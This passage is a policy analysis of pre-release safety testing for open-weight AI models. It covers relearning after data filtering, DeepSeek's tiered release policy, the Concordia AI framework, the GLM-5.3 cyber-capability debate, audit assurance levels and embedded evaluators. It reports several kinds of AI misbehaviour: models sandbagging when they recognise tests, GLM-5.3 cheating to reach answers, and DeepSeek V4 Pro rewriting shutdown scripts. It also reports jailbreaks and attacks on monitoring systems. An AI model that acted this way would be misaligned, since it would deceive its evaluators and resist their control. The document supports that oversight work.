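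The details of the filter seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI roughly halved the material in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores, though halving a topic is very different from removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple tendencies such as offensive language. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

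In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the durability result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They first changed the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models in a way that took little compute, left each model's answers the same and altered only how quickly it learned. They then retrained the models. The table gives average accuracy on biology questions after 293 updates.

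| Model | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After the change, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in retraining and closed more than half of the gap on new questions. The unfiltered model could also be made to look more resistant than the filtered one on new questions, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a measure of how much information a released model contains cannot, by itself, guarantee that relearning will be slow.

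These results come from three runs of each model, which often differed by several points, and from 293 updates, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study. They show that slow relearning may be partly an accident of how the weights are arranged, which an attacker can change. Filtering may still help, since a filtered model starts with less dangerous knowledge, but a developer that relies on it should repeat its durability tests after rearranging the weights.

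### Comparison with other models

To estimate marginal risk, a developer has to compare the altered model with what people can already get. A fair comparison would give every model the same retraining and tools, but this is expensive. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and compared it with three open competitors that it had not retrained: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The uneven comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, so it does not weaken OpenAI's conclusion that the release would add little risk.

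The biology comparison with o3 is biased in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, to approximate what a skilled attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. Real attackers had to get past o3's safeguards and could lose their accounts, so the scores understate what an unrestricted gpt-oss would have added for them.

The comparison with other open models also depended on the test. Before any retraining, and without a browser, at least one other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology evaluations. But gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models at troubleshooting laboratory procedures that experts had written from their own experience. Novices are particularly likely to lack this practical knowledge, so a developer should report such a result separately instead of averaging it with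 the others.

Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open model needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to save effort while the best closed models are not very dangerous. But if those models become capable of causing mass casualties, an open model could be well below them and still be too dangerous to publish. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this with separate limits on unacceptable capabilities, which should take priority over the comparison.

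### Tests with tools and documents

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information about biological threats when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool retrieved it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics helped at first, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

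It is hard to judge how much this reduces the value of filtering. Someone who already has the right paper has solved part of the problem without the model, but a model that explains the paper and answers questions could still help a novice a great deal. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than beginners, so a model with no training in a field might also search it badly. They knew of no direct test of this on large models. A developer could run one by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same tasks with no documents, with the relevant documents, and with open web access.

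Tests with web access need some care because the model may find the answers online, and a high score might then reflect only its ability to look them up. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to their hacking puzzles and saw no cheating.

### Why the results are lower bounds

Attackers within a given budget could make a vast number of versions of a model, and a developer can test only a few of them. Whatever the test measures,

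highest score among the versions tested ≤ highest score among all possible versions.

If the best of 20 altered copies solves 40% of the tasks, attackers with the same budget could reach at least 40%. Testing another copy could raise that figure but not lower it. To set an upper bound on what attackers could reach, testers would have to test every version or prove that no version could do better, and nobody can do either for a large language model. Counting the teams that tried and failed, as in the previous section, gives an upper bound only on the success rate of similar teams.

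Strictly speaking, tampering tests provide higher lower bounds on a model's worst behavior than ordinary tests do, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe. They can still give a reasonable estimate of the worst behavior that attackers clearly weaker than the testing team could elicit, so it matters that OpenAI used its best methods. The estimate becomes less reliable as outsiders' methods improve.

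Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, so a model could do well on them without enabling anyone to make a weapon. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

### Better techniques after release

People often find ways to improve a model's performance after its release. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can significantly improve on its advertised performance. They call these potential gains "capability overhangs" and say that researchers do not understand them well in open-weight models.

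A developer can roughly estimate how much higher a model's score could go by plotting the score against the effort spent on raising it. If the score is still climbing when the testers run out of time, the maximum is probably well above their last result. METR asked OpenAI for such plots in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI published them for one evaluation, a multiple-choice biology test. Having many copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve the score on that test, so there was little more to gain from that technique.

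Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for vulnerabilities, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. As computing gets cheaper, more groups will be able to afford hundreds of attempts with the same weights.

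Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tools or form of release. This closely resembles aviation's change impact analysis. After the weights are published, however, a developer can use new test results only to warn defenders and inform the next release. It therefore needs a safety margin before publication, as in the safety case described earlier, and nobody has established how large that margin should be. A developer could start to estimate it by measuring how much new techniques improved its earlier models in the year or two after their release.

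### Models that recognise tests

All these tests depend on the model doing its best when examined. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn in their Singapore report that a model which recognises a test may understate its harmful capabilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. A developer could then publish the weights because of a low score and later find that the model can do much more.

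Adversarial fine-tuning may reduce this problem because it rewards the model for succeeding at tasks it might otherwise fail on purpose. Testers who have the weights can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Neither method is certain to work, and the Singapore report's list of research still to be done includes evaluations that remain valid when a model knows it is being tested.

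Hosting the model for a period before publishing its weights could also reveal sandbagging, if the developer compares the model's behavior in tests with its behavior with real users.

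## What do developers of open-weight models check today?

Most developers of open-weight models seem to do little testing of what people could do with an altered copy, but a few have gone further. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version it had retrained for harmful work. Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling that no longer refused requests, and DeepSeek announced in December 2026 that its most capable models must pass extra checks before it publishes their weights. All of these companies choose their own tests and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

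### How many developers run suitable tests

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers evaluated the open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. They therefore propose "proportional evaluation" and check each model family against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

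That result may overstate the problem. If many of the 37 families are small models that could not help anyone do serious harm, their developers had little reason to run elaborate tests. Some developers may also have run tests that they did not publish. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls it "uncommon in practice" to analyse the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Its sources include Paskov and colleagues, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

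Cost is probably one reason. Casper and colleagues note that tampering tests are particularly difficult to run on many models because fine-tuning takes so much computing. A test on the scale of OpenAI's would be very expensive for a small company. The review also ended in April, before Inkling, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's policy appeared, so practice may have improved since then.

### DeepSeek's policy

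DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on December 3, 2026, about a week after Concordia AI published an outside assessment of one of DeepSeek's models. The policy requires one approval for offering a model through DeepSeek's own service and another for publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model cleared for the service does not automatically qualify for publication. Separate approvals are sensible because the filters that make the hosted version acceptable do not come with the weights.

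DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company asks what the model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available for a given form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A hosted model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so may be fairly safe. The same finding is less reassuring for open weights because fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies.

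DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each risk area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a high overall ranking does not decide the tier.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
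|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to that model, but below the frontier models | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | The analysis shows a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

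Suppose DeepSeek used the cybersecurity scores from Epoch AI described earlier, on which GLM-5.3 had 160 and the best closed models had 171. A new model would be in L1 if it scored 155, L2 if it scored 165, and L3 if it scored 171. A model in L3 for cybersecurity might be in L1 for biology. The release decision presumably depends on the highest tier, because a company cannot publish a model's weights for biology and withhold them for cybersecurity.

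A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. To judge how close a model comes to one, the company estimates how severe and how likely each harm is and records how uncertain the estimate is. It also records the marginal contribution to risk and the cumulative one, which should help it notice if a series of small additions becomes a large one. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after publication. If the residual risk is unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

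The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose model. In the card, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results of internal and external tests, and give its reasons for the release decision. These reasons may be the most useful part, because readers can compare them with the test results.

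### What DeepSeek's policy leaves open

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have already published. In the example above, if a competitor released the weights of a model that scored 168, DeepSeek's model, which scored 165, would drop from L2 to L1. It would no longer need the committee's approval, although it would be just as dangerous as before. A comparison with a baseline from a fixed date would reveal this drift. The record of cumulative risk might also reveal it, but that would help only if someone acted on the record.

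The boundaries between tiers are comparisons rather than numerical limits, and the size of the safety margin at L3 is a matter of judgement. 程 lists how to quantify this margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve. DeepSeek must record the margin internally but need not publish it, so readers of a model card might learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient but not how large it was.

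The committee has little independence because its regular members all work for the company that wants to release the model, and some come from the company's model team. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether the company will keep its promises.

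The required test may also be too weak. 刘 reports that DeepSeek will leave out its hosted service's external safeguards when it tests each candidate for publication. But the model's built-in refusals could still lower its score, as they did for gpt-oss. If DeepSeek tests only the unaltered weights, it could place a model in too low a tier.

The licence is also unresolved. According to 程, licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in all four risk areas. DeepSeek has so far published its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use them, so it would have to add terms or change licences.

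### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, offers guidance to developers whose open-weight models approach the frontier. It sets out four dimensions for judging a release.

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model and what oversight exists there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless operators and faults in the model itself.
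- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a harm possible. The most important capabilities are "bottlenecks", without which an attacker would fail.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk the release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. For example, a model that helps people design a pathogen is less dangerous if every supplier of synthetic DNA checks its orders. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years. Published weights reach every country at once, including those where suppliers don't check orders, so a developer should probably not base its decision on the best-prepared country.

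Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the four dimensions together rather than apply a separate test to each. This avoids false precision, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk with filters and monitoring, and can refuse access to suspicious customers. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone from casual users to well-funded teams. Someone may also fine-tune the model to be more capable than the released version.

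Suppose a developer considers a closed model too dangerous if it scores above 60 on some test. An open-weight model scores 45 as released and 62 after a skilled team has fine-tuned it. Comparing the 45 with 60 would wrongly suggest that the model is safe to publish. The developer could avoid this mistake by setting a lower limit for the released version, perhaps 40, or by comparing the 62 with the original limit. Doing both would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. But even for the fine-tuned version, the limit should be somewhat below 60, because nobody will monitor the model's users.

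After this analysis, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even from altered versions |
| Yellow | Release the model in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers or a hosted service |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The rules for open-weight and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can sell access to a yellow-zone model to the general public with identity checks and filters. An open-weight developer loses both safeguards when it publishes the weights, so in practice it has to restrict who gets them. It could let approved users download the files, but any of those users could leak a copy.

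If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it. Tse and colleagues then look to the wider ecosystem, including the sites that host the files, to respond. They also recommend reporting wider uncertainty around the residual risk of open-weight models, because nobody knows how long the built-in safeguards will last.

Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the framework leaves loss of control out of the risks it covers for open weights, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows that publishing the weights makes this risk worse. The omission is defensible for a comparison of open and closed release, but a developer still needs to test for loss of control before releasing a model in either form.

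### GLM-5.3 and the argument about it

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, had already released GLM-5.3 in the stages described earlier. In an August 14, 2026 statement, it cited the risk that people would use the model for harm as well as good. The weights were public by early September. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of choosing the right form of release, but they do not say which zone the model falls in or what test result would have stopped publication.

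Anthropic's staff were much less satisfied. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

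This comparison shows that GLM-5.3 was easier to misuse on its first day than Claude, but exaggerates what better safeguards could have achieved. Because people can remove safeguards from published weights, stronger safeguards would mainly have delayed less skilled attackers. The model's capability therefore matters more than its safeguards to the decision to publish.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Anthropic had considered this capability dangerous enough to restrict Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, while Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about four months later. By then those defenders had used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the world was somewhat better prepared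 for GLM-5.3's release.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so readers have reason to be cautious about its warning. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which sells no models, had also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is only weak evidence that the release was safe. A month is a short time, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used, because nobody monitors a private copy.

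Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Later tests, described in an October 29 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. One possible defence is to shorten the gap between the fix and the update, which would leave attackers less time.

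The security company Irregular also tested the model and had some success with multi-stage attacks. But GLM-5.3 violated instructions in a separate evaluation, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some correct answers by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model got its score before using that score to decide on a release.

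Others in the debate care more about who controls AI. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both companies have money at stake. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming concentrated. Safety tests cannot refute that argument, because they measure the risks of releasing a model and not the benefits. But the argument does not establish that a particular model is safe to publish, and a developer could pursue the same aim with a less dangerous one.

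### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling and its smaller version were less capable than the best models, so Thinking Machines mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its staff tested what the models knew about weapons and cyberattacks and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested the models in 17 languages, using direct requests for harmful content and prompts with images and audio as well as text. The harmful prompts in this last set of tests came with similar-looking harmless ones, which helps to reveal whether a model refuses anything that looks suspicious.

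Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release.

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises tests |

The company also repeated its weapons and cybersecurity tests on the versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

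This was a more relevant test than leaving out a filter, but less demanding than OpenAI's, because OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. Inkling's result is better evidence of what the model already knew than of what a determined team could teach it. The test was probably enough for a model well below the frontier, but Inkling's developer expects to need a different approach as its models become more capable.

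Its conclusion also depends on which models are already public. After the release of GLM-5.3, a developer with a model slightly weaker at hacking could argue that publishing it would add little risk. Under DeepSeek's policy, that model would be in L1 for cybersecurity.

### What each stage of a release is for

Staged release is useful only if each stage produces evidence or protection that the next one needs. Thinking Machines gives each group of users a different task:

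1. Defenders get early access to the hosted model so that they can find weaknesses and repair their systems.
2. Vetted defenders get to fine-tune it. The winners of a US government competition in AI cybersecurity, for example, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
4. The public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect.

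These stages need not end with publication. The company recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and returning later to a model it has held back. The stages must also be fairly quick, because a defence built around an old model may do little against a new one.

The company has not yet decided how to measure whether defenders are ready or what should make it pause. Without these criteria, a developer can end up opening each stage of a release on schedule, whatever happened in the previous one.

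### How the practices compare

| Practice | What triggers extra checks | Main tests | Who approves | What the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | The model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model in a risk area | Tests without external safeguards, and an analysis of red lines | Internal ethics committee | Model card with a summary of results and the reasons for release |
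| Framework by Tse and colleagues | The model falls in the yellow or red zone | Tests on altered copies, and comparison with existing models | The developer | Model card, technical report and evaluation data |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's concern about misuse | Evaluation by security partners, then by Z.ai | Z.ai | A statement describing the stages |
| Inkling | The company's decision to publish weights | Internal tests, four outside testers, and versions trained to comply | Thinking Machines | A summary of the tests and conclusions |

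The first two rows describe what developers should do and the last two describe what they did, so the table may make DeepSeek and the framework look better than they should. DeepSeek's rules are the most specific about when extra approval is necessary, while the framework has the more demanding tests. A developer could combine them by using DeepSeek's tiers and choosing a model's tier based on the score of its best altered copy.

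In every row, the developer makes the final decision. Outsiders can judge that decision only if they know which result would have changed it, and none of these developers has published such a limit in advance. Publishing one would take little work compared with running the tests. The limit might be badly chosen, but the developer could no longer adjust it after seeing the score.

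## Who outside the developer reviews a model before release?

Outside evaluators now examine some frontier models closely, but they rarely do so before a developer publishes weights, and the developer still decides whether to release. The evaluators with the deepest access work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly on questions other than open-weight releases. DeepSeek paid for an independent assessment of one of its open-weight models, but the results came out fifteen weeks after the weights. The law adds fairly little outside review. The European Union requires developers of the most capable open-weight models to test them, a US government testing programme reportedly leaves out open weights, and China has not settled on a rule.

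### Four levels of AI assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of AI companies. An AAL reflects how much confidence people can place in the auditor's conclusion, whereas an assurance level in aviation reflects how much harm the software could do. A high-level audit could therefore establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

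| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Capabilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment |
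| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Completely new ways of evading checks |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests but largely accepts what the company says about everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a government that expects the company to cheat, for example under a treaty between the United States and China.

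Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

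Some developers of open-weight models would belong in the most advanced group. Brundage and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that this group could include any company that in the past year had produced a system less than three months behind the best. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public models when its weights came out, so Moonshot would qualify.

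AAL-1 is a weak check on open weights because an auditor who can only send prompts cannot find out what a team could do by retraining the model. Brundage and colleagues recognise that auditors need versions of the model without safeguards to put an upper bound on risk, and that higher levels of assurance will probably require the ability to modify the model. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Once weights are published, a lapsed finding could only serve as a warning to people who already have copies.

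They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor might approve a well-protected public product while the company lets some customers use a version with weaker safeguards. A company-wide review matters less for a decision to publish one set of weights, but the auditor would still need to know who made the decision and what test results they saw.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

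In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

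Anthropic can require redactions, though, and these can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

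METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. This is valuable because readers at least know that something important is missing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But it also used its freedom to publish an awkward conclusion, that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

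Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough. He argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

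Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and METR does not, which is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator. METR can still be useful, since outsiders learn things from its reports that Anthropic would not otherwise have told them. Its staffing may also improve, as METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

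Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A joint investment of this size makes Accenture a business partner, which fits those criteria poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

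### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. They may consult internal models, source code and training data, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge.

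Each organisation works within an agreed scope. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI can redact confidential information from the results and ask for a delay before publication.

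Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, and soon used it. By early December it was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. If Apollo eventually reports that it found no such behavior, readers will know that the limits may have kept it from finding any.

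The work at both companies seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The evaluators see far more than an AAL-1 auditor would, and METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to AAL-2. But the pilots at OpenAI cover less of the company's safety practices than an AAL-2 audit would. A narrow review can still find faults. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

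None of these arrangements is mainly about whether to publish a model's weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also concerned AI agents that the companies used internally. Such work can show whether a company is generally careful, but not what a criminal could do with a retrained copy of a particular model.

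### METR's review of gpt-oss

Only one of the reviews METR had published by November 2026 dealt with an open-weight release. It covered OpenAI's tampering tests for gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI kept its scope narrow. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, but only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

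METR began with a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini. It reviewed the method rather than running its own tests, so the review falls short of AAL-1. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations METR made for drawing out capabilities, but only two of the six for additional tests.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, which came out about eleven weeks after the weights. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an early draft, but METR did not change its conclusions. Despite these limits, the review had the great advantage of giving OpenAI advice while it could still improve the tests and, if the results were bad, keep the weights private.

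### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's outside assessment had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to METR's. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) and agreed in advance to a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek therefore had less control over the published text than Anthropic or OpenAI had over METR's.

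Concordia AI had shallower access, however. It tested the model as a black box, sending prompts through an API and examining the outputs. Because it saw few secrets, the developer may have had little reason to demand redactions.

A fixed fee removes the most obvious financial pressure, but an evaluator may still hope for more work from the same client. Concordia AI had also written its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models compared. Neither connection shows that the findings are wrong, but a second assessment by an evaluator without these ties would be useful.

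The tests covered five areas of risk.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Exceeds human baselines on selected tests, and may help with some tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work |
| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge, but is not the strongest of the models tested |
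| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy or improve itself, but rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. This would have put it in L1, the tier with the fewest conditions, under the policy DeepSeek published a week later. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the seemingly alarming shutdown result because the model often recognised that kind of test as a test.

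The safeguards were much less reassuring than the capabilities. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but the scores without guardrails are more relevant to an open-weight release.

The testing was black-box, so the finding that V4 Pro is below the frontier applies only to the model as DeepSeek released it, not to versions others might retrain.

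The assessment's main limitation was its timing. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, says it appeared on Hugging Face on August 13, 2026. Concordia AI published its findings 105 days later, on November 26. The findings can help businesses decide how to deploy the model and may help DeepSeek with its next one, but DeepSeek could not have recalled the weights even if the results had been worse.

An earlier test had shown why a review before publication would have been useful. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on the previous version of V4 Pro for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The model refused every direct request for harmful help, but its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

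Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer than this one. The two organisations measured safety differently, so their figures do not show how much of the weakness remained.

Open weights make this sort of outside testing easier, including for governments, which is a fair point in favour of openness. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. Several groups may therefore examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than they could a closed one. But unless the developer shares the weights early, they can only start once it is too late to withhold them.

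### What European law requires

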